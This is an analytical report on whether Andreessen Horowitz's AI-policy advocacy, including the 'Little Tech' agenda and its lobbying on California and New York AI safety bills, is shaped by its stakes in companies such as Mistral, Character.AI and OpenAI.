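# Andreessen Horowitz's AI investments and the conflict-of-interest charge against its policy advocacy

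## The firm, its podcast and the charge against it

Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is an American venture capital firm that raises money from large investors and buys shares in technology companies, most of them young. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009 and are its principal owners. The firm made its name by investing in Skype, Facebook and Twitter and by deliberately building its own brand, a practice that, according to Fortune (2026), was new to venture capital in the 2010s and is now standard. The Reuters reporters Sophia and Hu wrote that the firm had more than $90 billion under management by January 2026.

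Since late 2023 a16z has also campaigned on public policy, including for light regulation of AI. The founders present this as a defence of "Little Tech", their name for technology startups, and make the case in essays and on their podcast, The Ben & Marc Show. But a16z owns stakes in many AI companies, and the value of those stakes depends partly on how governments regulate AI. Critics say the firm is simply protecting its holdings.

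### How a venture firm earns its money

A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. *16 Definitions on the Economics of VC* (Kupor, 2016), published on a16z's website, explains how this works. The outside investors, or limited partners, are university endowments, pension funds, foundations, insurers, rich families and sovereign wealth funds. They commit a sum to a fund but have no say in what it buys. The firm's own people, the general partners, make those decisions. They usually put in only 1 to 3 percent of the capital, and they owe the limited partners a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in those investors' best interests.

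General partners earn a management fee, which is a yearly charge based on the size of the fund that covers salaries and expenses, and carried interest, which is a share of the fund's profits. The customary rates are 2 percent for the fee and 20 percent for carried interest (Walker 2025, *New data*), though a16z's own terms may differ.

In Kupor's example, a fund of $100 million sells one of its companies and receives $60 million. If its other companies are worth $140 million on paper, the fund is in profit, and the general partners can take 20 percent of the cash, which is $12 million. If all the other companies fail, the fund has lost money, so the partners earn no carried interest and have to pay back anything they took early.

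A venture fund usually gets cash from an investment only when the company goes public or is acquired. Most funds run for ten years, with a few possible extensions, and a handful of big successes produce most of the return. The partners' earnings therefore depend on the price of a few companies at the time of sale. Regulation can affect that price directly, by raising a company's costs, or indirectly, for instance by barring the most likely buyer.

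### From a podcast to a policy programme

a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast* page lists about thirty episodes from August 2023 to November 2025. Most are about building startups, higher education, robotics or the history of the firm. One, from May 2025, was recorded at a16z's summit for its limited partners. Only a few are about policy, and those closely follow the firm's written announcements.

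On 14 December 2023, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would support political candidates for the first time. He called a16z "non-partisan, one issue voters". It would back anyone in favour of an "optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose anyone who wanted to choke off important technologies. He argued that startups needed a voice in Washington because Big Tech already had one and used it to pursue regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. On AI, he proposed that systems should have to comply with existing law, and that government should not regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and some lawmakers use their number as a threshold for deciding which developers a law covers.

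Horowitz and Andreessen returned to the same themes in "Politics & the Future of Tech", the April 2024 episode of The Ben & Marc Show. They discussed why Big Tech's political interests conflict with a good technological future and why AI should be decentralised. The episode notes refer listeners to the December essay and carry a standard notice that the views are those of the individuals, not a16z. That distinction is hard to maintain when the individuals own the firm and the episode promotes its political programme.

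Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) introduced the name "Little Tech" on 5 July 2024 in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They wrote that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, and that the firm would support politicians who helped startups, oppose those who did not and work with the undecided. They argued that startups that become dominant then lobby for rules that no newcomer can overcome, which leads to monopoly, low productivity growth and, eventually, national decline.

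Their specific complaints are more varied than that story suggests. They accuse agencies of using investigations and threats to hobble the blockchain industry and of pressing banks to drop startups they dislike. They object that defence procurement favours incumbents, that regulators are blocking big companies from buying startups, and that the government had proposed a tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of shares the owner has not yet sold. The last two directly affect how a venture firm makes money. They end by calling for deregulation of health care, education and housing, more nuclear power, more skilled immigration, a military supplied by new companies, and government help for American technology firms abroad.

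Eleven days later, the founders devoted an 85-minute episode to the essay, compared Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's policies on AI, crypto and tax, and endorsed Trump. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) reported that Horowitz listed three things that were "literally at stake" in the election, putting "the future of our business" ahead of new technology and America. SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024) quoted his endorsement, which he made on behalf of startups: "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice."

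The July essay has very little on AI beyond a complaint that agencies were getting permission to treat it as they had treated blockchain. Matt Perault, who leads the firm's work on AI policy, and Colin McCune, its head of government affairs, laid out a fuller programme in the autumn of 2025 in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a conversation on another of the firm's podcasts.

Its core is that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development alone. Anyone who used AI to cheat customers, discriminate or commit a crime would face the same consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law that applies without AI. Developers would not need a licence to build a model. Perault's example is Colorado, which passed a law requiring companies to determine whether their use of AI is high-risk and, if it is, to take steps such as impact assessments. He preferred a rival proposal that would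 have confirmed that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal. He acknowledged that existing law is "probably not where we end".

The firm also wants to protect open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. McCune worries that export controls on models could amount to a ban on open-source ones, since people in any country can download them. The firm wants federal preemption for model regulation, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. Congress would regulate model development and the states would police harmful conduct within their borders, so a developer in Washington state would not have to follow separate rules from California and New York.

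A rule against regulating AI development applies to companies of every size, but a company that spends billions on training a model benefits more from it than a five-person startup does.

### Two charges that often run together

A 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients. The definition fits other fields too. Under it, a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if every prescription is sound, because the shares create the risk. The definition also assumes a primary interest that the person is supposed to serve, and critics of a16z have two different ones in mind.

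One version of the charge is that a16z fights rules that would protect the public from harmful AI because they would also cost the firm money. Johnston (2026) makes this case in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a survey of 18 of the firm's investments for The Midas Project, a watchdog group. Johnston argues that many of the companies broke rules or exploited gaps in consumer protection, that the firm profited while the public was harmed, and that the firm now wants to shape the law. McCune tells lawmakers that a16z's interests align with the country's, though he concedes that this sounds like "pitching my book", or talking up what he owns.

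The charge doesn't quite fit the definition of a conflict of interest, because nobody appointed a16z to judge on the public's behalf, and lawmakers expect lobbyists to favor the interests they represent. The charge is stronger when the founders ask to be heard as more than lobbyists, as when they tell a general audience that policy towards startups will decide whether America stays prosperous and safe.

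The other primary interest is that of small startups, and the definition fits well here because a16z's founders volunteered to represent them. Perault says the Little Tech essay made him notice an "empty seat" in policy discussions, which a16z now fills. Yet the firm owns shares in only some startups, and others compete with those. Its companies are also not all little. In August 2026, George and Raghuram (2026) announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that the firm's fund for later-stage companies had reached $8.5 billion, and cited SpaceX and Databricks as examples of how to keep growing. Three days earlier, a16z had announced a separate $1.1 billion fund for AI hardware, according to Stanciuc's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (2026). The firm is also an incumbent in venture capital. The $15 billion it raised in January 2026 equals more than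 a fifth of the $66.1 billion that all US venture firms raised in 2025, a total given in Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). Andreessen has also sat for years on the board of Meta, which Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt calls "the most anti-little tech company around".

The two charges need different evidence. Suppose a law puts safety duties on AI developers but exempts small ones. If a16z fights it, the exempt startups gain little directly, so it is fair to ask whose interest the firm is serving, but this doesn't show whether the law would be good for the public. If a law instead puts the same heavy paperwork on everyone, a firm that opposes it may be representing startups faithfully, even if the public would be better off with the law.

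Neither charge is that a16z cheats its investors. The general partners owe a duty to the limited partners, and lobbying that raises the value of the fund's companies serves them. Kupor notes that most limited partners aim to keep 5 percent or less of their money in venture capital, so a pension fund's gains from a16z could be offset by losses in its other investments or by harm to its members. But the general partners' job is to earn a return on the fund.

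How much the firm's financial stake should reduce trust in its claims depends on the kind of claim. Readers can check Perault's case against the Colorado law without trusting him, by reading the statute, estimating what an impact assessment costs a small company and asking whether it reduces discrimination. But Andreessen and Horowitz give no figures when they write that a tax on unrealised gains "would absolutely kill both startups and the venture capital industry". The reader has only their word as experts, and their large financial interest is a good reason to discount it. A speaker with a financial interest can also mislead using only sound arguments, by leaving out those on the other side. General disclosure helps only a little. In the small print under the 2025 conversation, a16z warns that it "may maintain investments in the companies discussed", but listeners have to find out which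 ones themselves.

The founders cannot fairly object to this reasoning, because they use it themselves. Horowitz asks readers to distrust Big Tech's advice on regulation because Big Tech has monopolies to preserve.

### Karpf's version

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, made the plainest early statement of the charge six days after the Little Tech essay appeared. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) writes, "A16z is an investment portfolio. Its partners are just financial managers." He argues that the firm's politics follow from its investments. In his account, it wants the crypto industry to regulate itself because it owns a lot of crypto, and it wants government to leave AI alone because it owns AI startups. It also wants government contracts for those startups, so he concludes that it is not libertarian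 on principle. He says it dislikes taxes on venture profits because it would have to pay them.

His sharpest argument is that the firm opposes Big Tech companies only where they compete with its portfolio, and is happy to see them buy its startups "because that's a liquidity event", which lets investors turn shares into cash. The Little Tech essay's complaint about blocked acquisitions supports this. The complaint is odd in an essay about incumbents who stifle their challengers, since an incumbent can get rid of a challenger by buying it, but it makes sense coming from an investor who needs to sell.

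But founders often want to sell too, and the prospect of a sale helps persuade investors to fund them, so the point does not show that a16z is betraying the startups in its portfolio. The startups with a grievance are those that remain independent and now face a rival with a bigger owner. "Little Tech" covers both groups, even though their interests in acquisitions can conflict.

Karpf is less convincing on what the firm opposes. He says the agenda amounts to opposing a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that prevents outright fraud, and he cites warnings from the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, that AI companies should not misrepresent their products. The essay does attack "brute force investigations". But the programme Perault described a year later would have government enforce consumer protection law, which covers deceiving customers about a product, against harmful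 uses of AI. A policy statement can't establish whether a16z would welcome such enforcement against its own companies.

In *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, a reply to Horowitz's first essay, Karpf (2023) called the behaviour "the most common type of corporate behavior" and challenged readers to name a corporate political fund that gives differently. He objected that a16z presented this behaviour as idealism and treated regulatory capture as an enemy only when someone else stood to benefit.

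Karpf bases his case on the match between the firm's policy positions and its portfolio. That match is evidence that the firm has a financial interest in those positions, but weaker evidence that the interest motivates them, because a sincere believer in startups would also invest in them, lobby for them and take much the same positions. Telling the two motives apart requires looking at particular rules and holdings, and at cases where the portfolio and a belief in startups would favor different policies. Karpf's article, written in the first week of the Little Tech campaign, does not discuss any specific AI bill.

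## What the firm owns and how AI rules would change its value

Outsiders can learn which companies a16z has backed, but rarely how much of each it owns. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government, counted at least 142 AI companies in the portfolio in July 2026 and put AI's share of the firm's new capital that year at about 40 percent. a16z publishes its own list of investments, but the list omits companies that have not agreed to disclosure, according to the small print on *Builders We've Backed*, a page on the firm's past successes.

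Many of these companies are young and small, but more of the firm's money goes to larger ones. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz's shiny, new $15 billion* that, of the $15 billion the firm raised in January 2026, $6.75 billion went to its fund for later-stage companies. The funds for AI applications and infrastructure got $1.7 billion each. A rule that hurts one frontier lab could therefore cost a16z more than one that hurts dozens of startups.

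### Mistral

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, builds open-source models. On 11 December 2023, a16z's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, announced that a16z had led Mistral's €385 million Series A, an early funding round. The round valued Mistral at €2 billion including the new money, according to the announcement, *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023). Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, took a board seat.

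a16z invested again in 2024, when Mistral raised €600 million, and still holds its stake. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names it among the existing investors that joined a €3 billion round in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The company's value has risen more than tenfold since the Series A, though a16z's original shares have gained less than that because each round created new ones. Midha has since told colleagues that he was setting up an outside venture, AMP, to supply computing power and capital to AI labs, as The Information reported. In June 2026 a16z's *Anjney Midha* page still listed him as a venture partner and a member of Mistral's board.

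Rules on open models matter most to Mistral, especially those in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. It exempts open-source models from some of the documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training takes more than 10^25 FLOPs, so the exemption helps Mistral less as its models grow.

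Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was arguing in public in November 2023 that the Act should regulate products and leave the underlying models alone. EU negotiators reached their political deal on 9 December, two days before the lawyers' announcement. These dates don't fit the idea that a16z bought a stake and then had Mistral lobby to protect it. They don't prove that Mistral acted independently either, because the investor and the company were probably in talks by then. But Mistral had its own reasons to want light rules, and a16z chose a company that already shared its views. The firm's investment announcement begins "AI should be open", and on the same day as the lawyers' announcement it released *Safety in Numbers*, a podcast in which Midha and Mensch (2023) discussed the case for open models.

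In Sifted's *A16z's Anjney Midha on backing Mistral, Black Forest Labs* (2025), Midha played down regulation, saying that Europe's most urgent bottleneck was "not necessarily policymakers or regulators" but large companies that were slow to adopt AI. If he is right, the Act has only a modest effect on what Mistral is worth. He had some reason to be diplomatic, since Mistral was courting European governments as customers, but his remark fits poorly with the founders' claim that bad policy is the greatest threat to startups.

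### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, from celebrities to invented friends. a16z led its Series A in March 2023. Kalley Huang of The Information reported that a16z and others invested $150 million at a $1 billion valuation. In *Investing in Character.AI*, Wang (2023) announced the deal for a16z and said she would join the board. She praised a product that "captures and holds the consumer's attention" and reported that users spent an average of two hours a day on it. She listed mental health and "both platonic and romantic relationships" among its uses.

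In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's two founders and licensed its technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI used the money to buy out its investors and handed ownership to its employees, according to EM360Tech, which cites the Financial Times. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reported that investors would receive $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the 2023 round. At that rate the $150 million became about $375 million in 17 months. The amount a16z received is not public, but a buyout would have ended its stake.

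Afterwards, in October 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, and other families brought similar cases. On 20 May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. That is the only substantive ruling listed in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets up to 25 October 2026. Character.AI settled, and the courts dismissed the settled cases in October 2026. Moen found that no court has held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

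Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Dupré (2026) described significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of 40 attorneys general (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026) asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale. Their filing alleges that the company presented its product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

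The investors sold at a large profit before any court had examined the product, leaving the employees who took over the company with the lawsuits. Rules on companion chatbots and on liability would have affected a16z's return only if they came before August 2024, or if Google had expected them and offered less.

The sale also weakens one obvious version of the conflict-of-interest charge. The Revolving Door Project records that a16z has paid lobbyists in California since 2025 to oppose AB 1064, a child safety bill that the governor vetoed, and to lobby on SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. By then the firm had apparently sold its Character.AI shares, so it can't have been protecting them. It may have been protecting other holdings, since Johnston's survey for the Midas Project refers to companion "apps" in the plural, and the same kind of liability now threatens OpenAI, a much bigger company.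 *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Florida had sued OpenAI, and Moen lists further state suits from October.

### OpenAI and other frontier labs

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. SoftBank led the round together with a16z and four other investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round* (2026), but a16z can have supplied only a small part of the money. Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Individual investors supplied almost $3 billion of the remaining $12 billion. Everyone else, including a16z, therefore put in about $9 billion, enough to buy roughly 1 percent of the company. Any shares a16z bought in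 earlier years would add to its stake. Neither report mentions a board seat for the firm.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in a larger round at $1.4 trillion or more. If the smaller round closes at $1.25 trillion, the March investors will have a paper gain of a little under 50%.

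Laws aimed at frontier labs affect OpenAI directly. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. a16z lobbied against SB 53, and the Revolving Door Project reports that New York's governor signed a much narrower version of the RAISE Act after lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others. Both laws put their main duties on the biggest developers, so the interests of a frontier lab and a small startup differ here. Both became law in 2025, so a16z's purchase in the March 2026 round can't explain its lobbying, though earlier stakes in frontier labs could.

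The direct cost of such a law to OpenAI is also small. If the company had to hire 100 people at $500,000 a year each, the $50 million bill would be about 0.2 percent of its sales, which were running at an annual rate of more than $24 billion in March. A rule that made the company pay for harm done by its chatbots, or that delayed each new model by several months, could cost far more.

a16z has also backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so whatever stake the firm kept now depends on rockets and satellites as well as on AI rules. Fundable's *Andreessen Horowitz*, an investment database entry, names two more labs among the firm's notable investments: Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both founded by former leaders of OpenAI. Like OpenAI and xAI, they would benefit from a national rule that replaced a set of differing state laws, provided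 the national rule was the lighter one.

### Andreessen's seat on Meta's board

Andreessen has sat on the board of Meta, formerly Facebook, since 2008 and has a legal duty to its shareholders. Meta develops its own open-source AI models, called Llama. It competes with Mistral, but both companies gain from rules that favour open models.

A16z and Meta also have a common interest in acquisitions. *Builders We've Backed* lists Instagram and Oculus, two a16z companies that Facebook bought while Andreessen was on its board. Meta had also shown interest in taking over Character.AI, according to EM360Tech. In such a sale, a16z wants a high price and Meta a low one, and a director with ties to both would normally stay out of the decision. But both companies want regulators to allow the sale, so the Little Tech agenda's complaint about blocked acquisitions serves Meta as well as a16z, whether or not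 Andreessen had Meta in mind.

### What a rule could cost the fund and its managers

In a hypothetical example that doesn't describe any actual a16z holding, a fund pays $100 million for a stake in an AI company and later sells it for $500 million. The managers take 20 percent of the gain as carried interest, and the rest of the fund breaks even. The example excludes management fees. A new rule might lower or raise the sale price by 10 percent.

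| | No new rule | Rule lowers value by 10% | Rule raises value by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $500m | $450m | $550m |
| Gain over the $100m cost | $400m | $350m | $450m |
| Managers' carried interest (20% of gain) | $80m | $70m | $90m |
| Left for the limited partners | $420m | $380m | $460m |

The harmful rule costs the fund $50 million, of which the managers lose $10 million and the limited partners lose $40 million. The managers' payment falls by 12.5 percent, more than the 10 percent fall in the sale price, because they earn a share only of the gain over the original $100 million. The effect is stronger for a less successful investment. If the stake would have sold for $110 million, a 10 percent cut turns the gain into a small loss, and the managers lose their entire $2 million payment.

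### When a rule raises a holding's value

AI regulation could help some of a16z's investments, such as Mistral, though critics often assume that any regulation would cost the firm money. Mistral sells what it calls "sovereign" AI to governments and companies that want to control their own data and audit the systems they use. If a European law required hospitals and banks to audit their AI, Mistral would have to spend money on compliance, but it might also win customers from American rivals whose models outsiders can't inspect.

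OpenAI could gain from regulation in a different way, because a licensing system with high fixed costs would be a nuisance to a company of its size but could put a new competitor out of business. This is the regulatory capture that Horowitz warned about in 2023, and a16z now owns part of a company that could profit from it. If the firm keeps opposing licences for AI models, it will be giving up a possible gain on OpenAI. That would be some evidence that it means what it says about startups, though it might also oppose licences because its other holdings would lose more than OpenAI would gain.

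The effect of public trust on a company's value is harder to estimate. If a law in 2023 had required strict age checks on companion chatbots, Character.AI would probably have had fewer users and a lower valuation. The law might also have prevented some of the harm that the families alleged and some of the lawsuits. But a16z seems to have sold in 2024, so it would have lost money from the slower growth and missed much of the benefit. An investor who expected to own the company in 2026 would have had more reason to welcome the law.

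Because a16z owns stakes in so many companies, the same rule can also help some of them and hurt others. Suppose the fund in the example has a $500 million stake in a frontier lab and a $5 million stake in each of 20 small startups. A safety law that exempts small developers lowers the value of the lab by 10 percent and raises that of the startups by 20 percent. The fund loses $50 million on the lab and gains $20 million on the startups, so it is $30 million poorer even though 20 of its 21 companies are better off. A firm that followed its financial interest would oppose this law, even if speaking for startups would mean supporting it.

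Nobody outside a16z can do this calculation for the real portfolio, since it requires the size of each stake and an estimate of how each rule would change its value. Karpf's argument that the firm's politics follow from its investments is easier to apply to one company and one rule than to the whole portfolio.

### The Midas Project's survey

In a January 2026 survey, Johnston examined what kinds of companies a16z is willing to fund. Johnston picked 18 investments as the firm's "most notorious" and says they are not a comprehensive overview. They include companion apps linked to suicide, a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models, gambling services that try to get around existing laws, and financial companies implicated in fraud. Johnston says a16z put hundreds of millions of dollars into the group. The firm did not respond to a request for comment.

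Doublespeed received $1 million from a16z's Speedrun programme in October 2025. It uses banks of physical phones to run thousands of fake social media accounts, which post AI-generated advertisements as if they came from real people. The accounts search and scroll like human users to avoid detection by the platforms. The founder, Zuhair Lakhani, said in an interview that the supplement advertising he had worked on earlier should be "kind of illegal". A law against undisclosed AI-generated advertising could put Doublespeed out of business. But $1 million is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of what a16z raised three months later, so the firm has almost no financial reason to lobby against such a law because of this holding.

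The survey's examples show that a16z has funded companies whose business depends on weak rules, or on breaking them. Johnston also writes that the cases indicate "a pattern of behavior", but a list chosen for notoriety can't establish how common the behaviour is. Fundable credits a16z with about 1,600 investments, so the 18 in the survey are roughly 1 percent, and any investor with that many companies would have some bad ones. *Builders We've Backed*, which includes Airbnb, Slack and Pinterest, is just as selective, and a16z warns there that the companies are not representative. To find out whether a16z's portfolio is worse than others, a researcher would have to draw random samples of its companies and those of a venture firm of similar size, then check both against the same record of lawsuits and penalties.

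## How the firm defends itself

Neither Andreessen nor Horowitz appears to have answered the portfolio charge directly. They argue in general terms that regulation hurts startups and the country. Andreessen still named regulation among the biggest barriers to progress when Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS interviewed him for *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). The firm's explanations of how its policy positions relate to its finances have come from its staff, mainly Perault and McCune.

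### An interest declared in public

The founders came closest to linking the firm's policy advocacy to its own interests in July 2024, when Horowitz listed the future of their business among the things at stake in the election. Perault went further in mid-2025, saying in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the firm's approach to AI policy was "connected in a really important way to the economics of the firm". His job reflects that connection. According to CSIS's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026), he runs the firm's AI policy strategy and also helps its portfolio companies deal with AI policy.

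On this defence, a16z deceives nobody, because a lawmaker who meets McCune knows he works for an investor and can discount what he says, as they could with a lobbyist for hospitals or farmers.

Disclosure is a fair answer to an accusation of secrecy, but critics mostly accuse the firm of having a conflict of interest. A lawmaker who knows about a lobbyist's stake still doesn't know whether a safety law would protect the public. Disclosure does even less to support the firm's claim to represent startups. A lawyer who admits to working for the other side still has a conflict. The client can find another lawyer, but startups outside a16z's portfolio never hired the firm and can't dismiss it.

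The firm's disclosures are also often too general to be useful. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a June 2024 interview, Midha (2024) attacked a California AI bill and praised Mistral and Facebook for releasing open models. The interview doesn't mention that Midha sat on Mistral's board or that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, Facebook's parent. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, made a better disclosure before the Perault interview when he told listeners that a16z had recently bought Turpentine, his podcast's network.

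### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen made his main argument before the firm's political campaign, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). The essay borrows a distinction between Baptists and bootleggers that the economist Bruce Yandle introduced forty years earlier. Both groups gained from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and the bootleggers got rich by selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from rules that keep competitors out. The Baptists make the rules respectable, he argues, while the bootleggers have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape the details.

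A month later Andreessen said on one of the firm's podcasts that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). He added that they wanted protection from open-source models as well as from startups. An a16z spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant.

He had some evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology executives had testified to Congress that May, and many of them later called for regulation. Perault recalled on a16z's podcast that people in both industry and government had proposed licences for frontier models and an international regime like the one for nuclear energy. A few companies also negotiated voluntary commitments with the White House, in talks that did not include other developers or represent future startups.

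The economic reasoning is sound too. If complying with a law costs every developer $2 million a year, that is about 0.008 percent of revenue for a company with $24 billion in sales, but 40 percent for a startup with $5 million in sales.

The firm's favourite historical example, the Dodd-Frank Act, is weaker. Andreessen and McCune both cite this banking law, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. McCune (2025) writes in *The Precautionary Empire* that more than a thousand small banks have closed since then while the biggest have grown. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the closures don't show what effect the law had.

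A larger problem is that the argument explains why a company might support a rule but doesn't show that the rule is bad. Bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether alcohol was harmful. The argument also applies to campaigns against regulation, which can have their own Baptists, such as programmers who sincerely believe in open research, and their own bootleggers, such as investors whose shares would lose value under the rules. By Andreessen's reasoning, lawmakers should be as suspicious of a16z as of OpenAI.

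The big companies haven't consistently behaved like bootleggers either. OpenAI lobbied alongside a16z to narrow New York's AI safety law. Perault says large companies and startups disagreed in 2023, when large companies were pushing for licences, but their positions have since converged. He says a16z won't oppose federal preemption just because big companies want it. That is reasonable, but it means Big Tech's support for a policy is no longer a reason to distrust it.

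Perault's caution about another California bill, SB 813, counts in the firm's favour. The bill would have given AI companies some protection from lawsuits if they joined an approved safety scheme. He liked the idea but withheld support in 2025 because small companies might not be able to afford the scheme, which would leave only large ones protected. Labenz, who often disagreed with him, thought this objection was worth raising with the bill's supporters.

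### The counter-charge against safety groups

McCune applies Andreessen's argument to the people who campaign for AI regulation. He writes that many advocacy groups get their money from large philanthropic networks and from established corporations that benefit from less competition. Effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good, has funded much work on AI risk. McCune said on the firm's podcast that the movement had spent ten years influencing think tanks and officials, that its spending "dwarfed" the industry's, and that a16z was catching up.

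McCune names no corporation and gives no figures, but he could have made a stronger case by citing Jaan Tallinn, a large donor to AI safety groups who led an early funding round for Anthropic. Anthropic is a frontier lab that might gain from rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Readers should know about Tallinn's investment when a group he funds recommends a law.

But a donor's stake in an AI company is a reason to check the group's arguments, just as a16z's portfolio is a reason to check Perault's. It doesn't remove a16z's own conflict of interest. Most donors also gain nothing financially from a safety law, while a16z's partners may gain from defeating one.

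Andreessen set a stricter standard in his 2023 essay, which suggested that anyone paid a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a "bootlegger," his term for someone who profits from new restrictions. By that standard, carried interest worth millions of dollars should also discredit an investor's reassurances about AI. It would be more sensible to hear both sides and examine their evidence.

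### The ten-year argument

Perault's most original defence is that a16z's investments give it a reason to want safe AI. When he worked at Facebook, employees received their shares over four years, while an a16z fund lasts ten years. He told Labenz that the firm would not earn the returns it wants if AI products boomed for a year and the market then crashed because they had hurt people. He said on a16z's podcast that scams and damage to communities were "not in our financial incentive".

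The size of the portfolio strengthens this argument. A scandal that frightened customers away from AI would hurt a firm with more than a hundred AI companies more than it would hurt any single startup. The firm therefore has a reason to support rules that stop one reckless company from driving away the others' customers.

But a ten-year fund doesn't have to hold each investment for ten years. Character.AI's investors were bought out about 17 months after a16z led its funding round, and before the first lawsuit over a user's death was filed. The firm may hold its late-stage investments only briefly too. It bought OpenAI shares in March 2026, and if OpenAI goes public in 2027 as planned, a16z could probably sell them within about two years of buying them.

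Even an investor who never sells bears only part of the harm. Suppose a product would do $1 billion of damage to people who don't own the company, and the resulting lawsuits and lost customers would reduce the company's value by $100 million. If preventing the damage cost the company $200 million, society would gain, but the company would have a net loss of $100 million, and a fund with a 10 percent stake would lose $10 million. The fund's managers would have a financial reason to oppose a law requiring prevention. Stronger liability could change this by making the company pay for more of the damage.

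Rare disasters are a particular problem because a fund can't lose more than it invested, however much harm follows. Venture firms are also used to failure. In *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025), Perault says the "batting average is low" and most companies never succeed in the market. A fund that depends on a few huge successes has good reason to accept a small chance of catastrophe for a large gain.

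Labenz raised the related objection that some harms are irreversible. If a laboratory accident had caused the COVID pandemic, he argued, a fine afterwards would have been useless. He also pointed out that ten years is longer than most people's forecasts for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. He suggested strict rules that would expire after three to five years. Perault said he liked experiments in general but compared a strict temporary regime to making a runner carry a 20-pound backpack for the first mile.

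### Laws that exempt small companies

Critics of the Little Tech argument reply that the main AI safety bills exempted nearly all startups. a16z opposed two of them, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after a super PAC funded by a16z had announced a campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

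| | Computation used to train a model | Cost or revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million in computing costs |
| RAISE Act, original version | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million in computing costs |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |

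A law's main duties applied only to developers that met both tests in its row. The supporters' page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* therefore said that most AI startups, and all companies that only build applications, would have little or nothing new to do.

Midha disagreed in June 2024, before the final amendments. He argued that nobody knew whether researchers' salaries, data, or earlier training runs counted towards the $100 million, and that large companies would use their lawyers to settle these questions in their own favour. The final text, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, resolved most of them by counting only the cost of computing, at average market rental prices when training began.

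Midha also argued that the computation threshold would soon apply to small developers, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Cheaper computing would let more companies reach 10^26 operations, but they would still be exempt if they spent less than $100 million. Better algorithms would let developers build powerful models with less computation, so the law would cover fewer powerful models and might miss dangerous ones, which is the opposite of his complaint.

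#### Open models and modified copies

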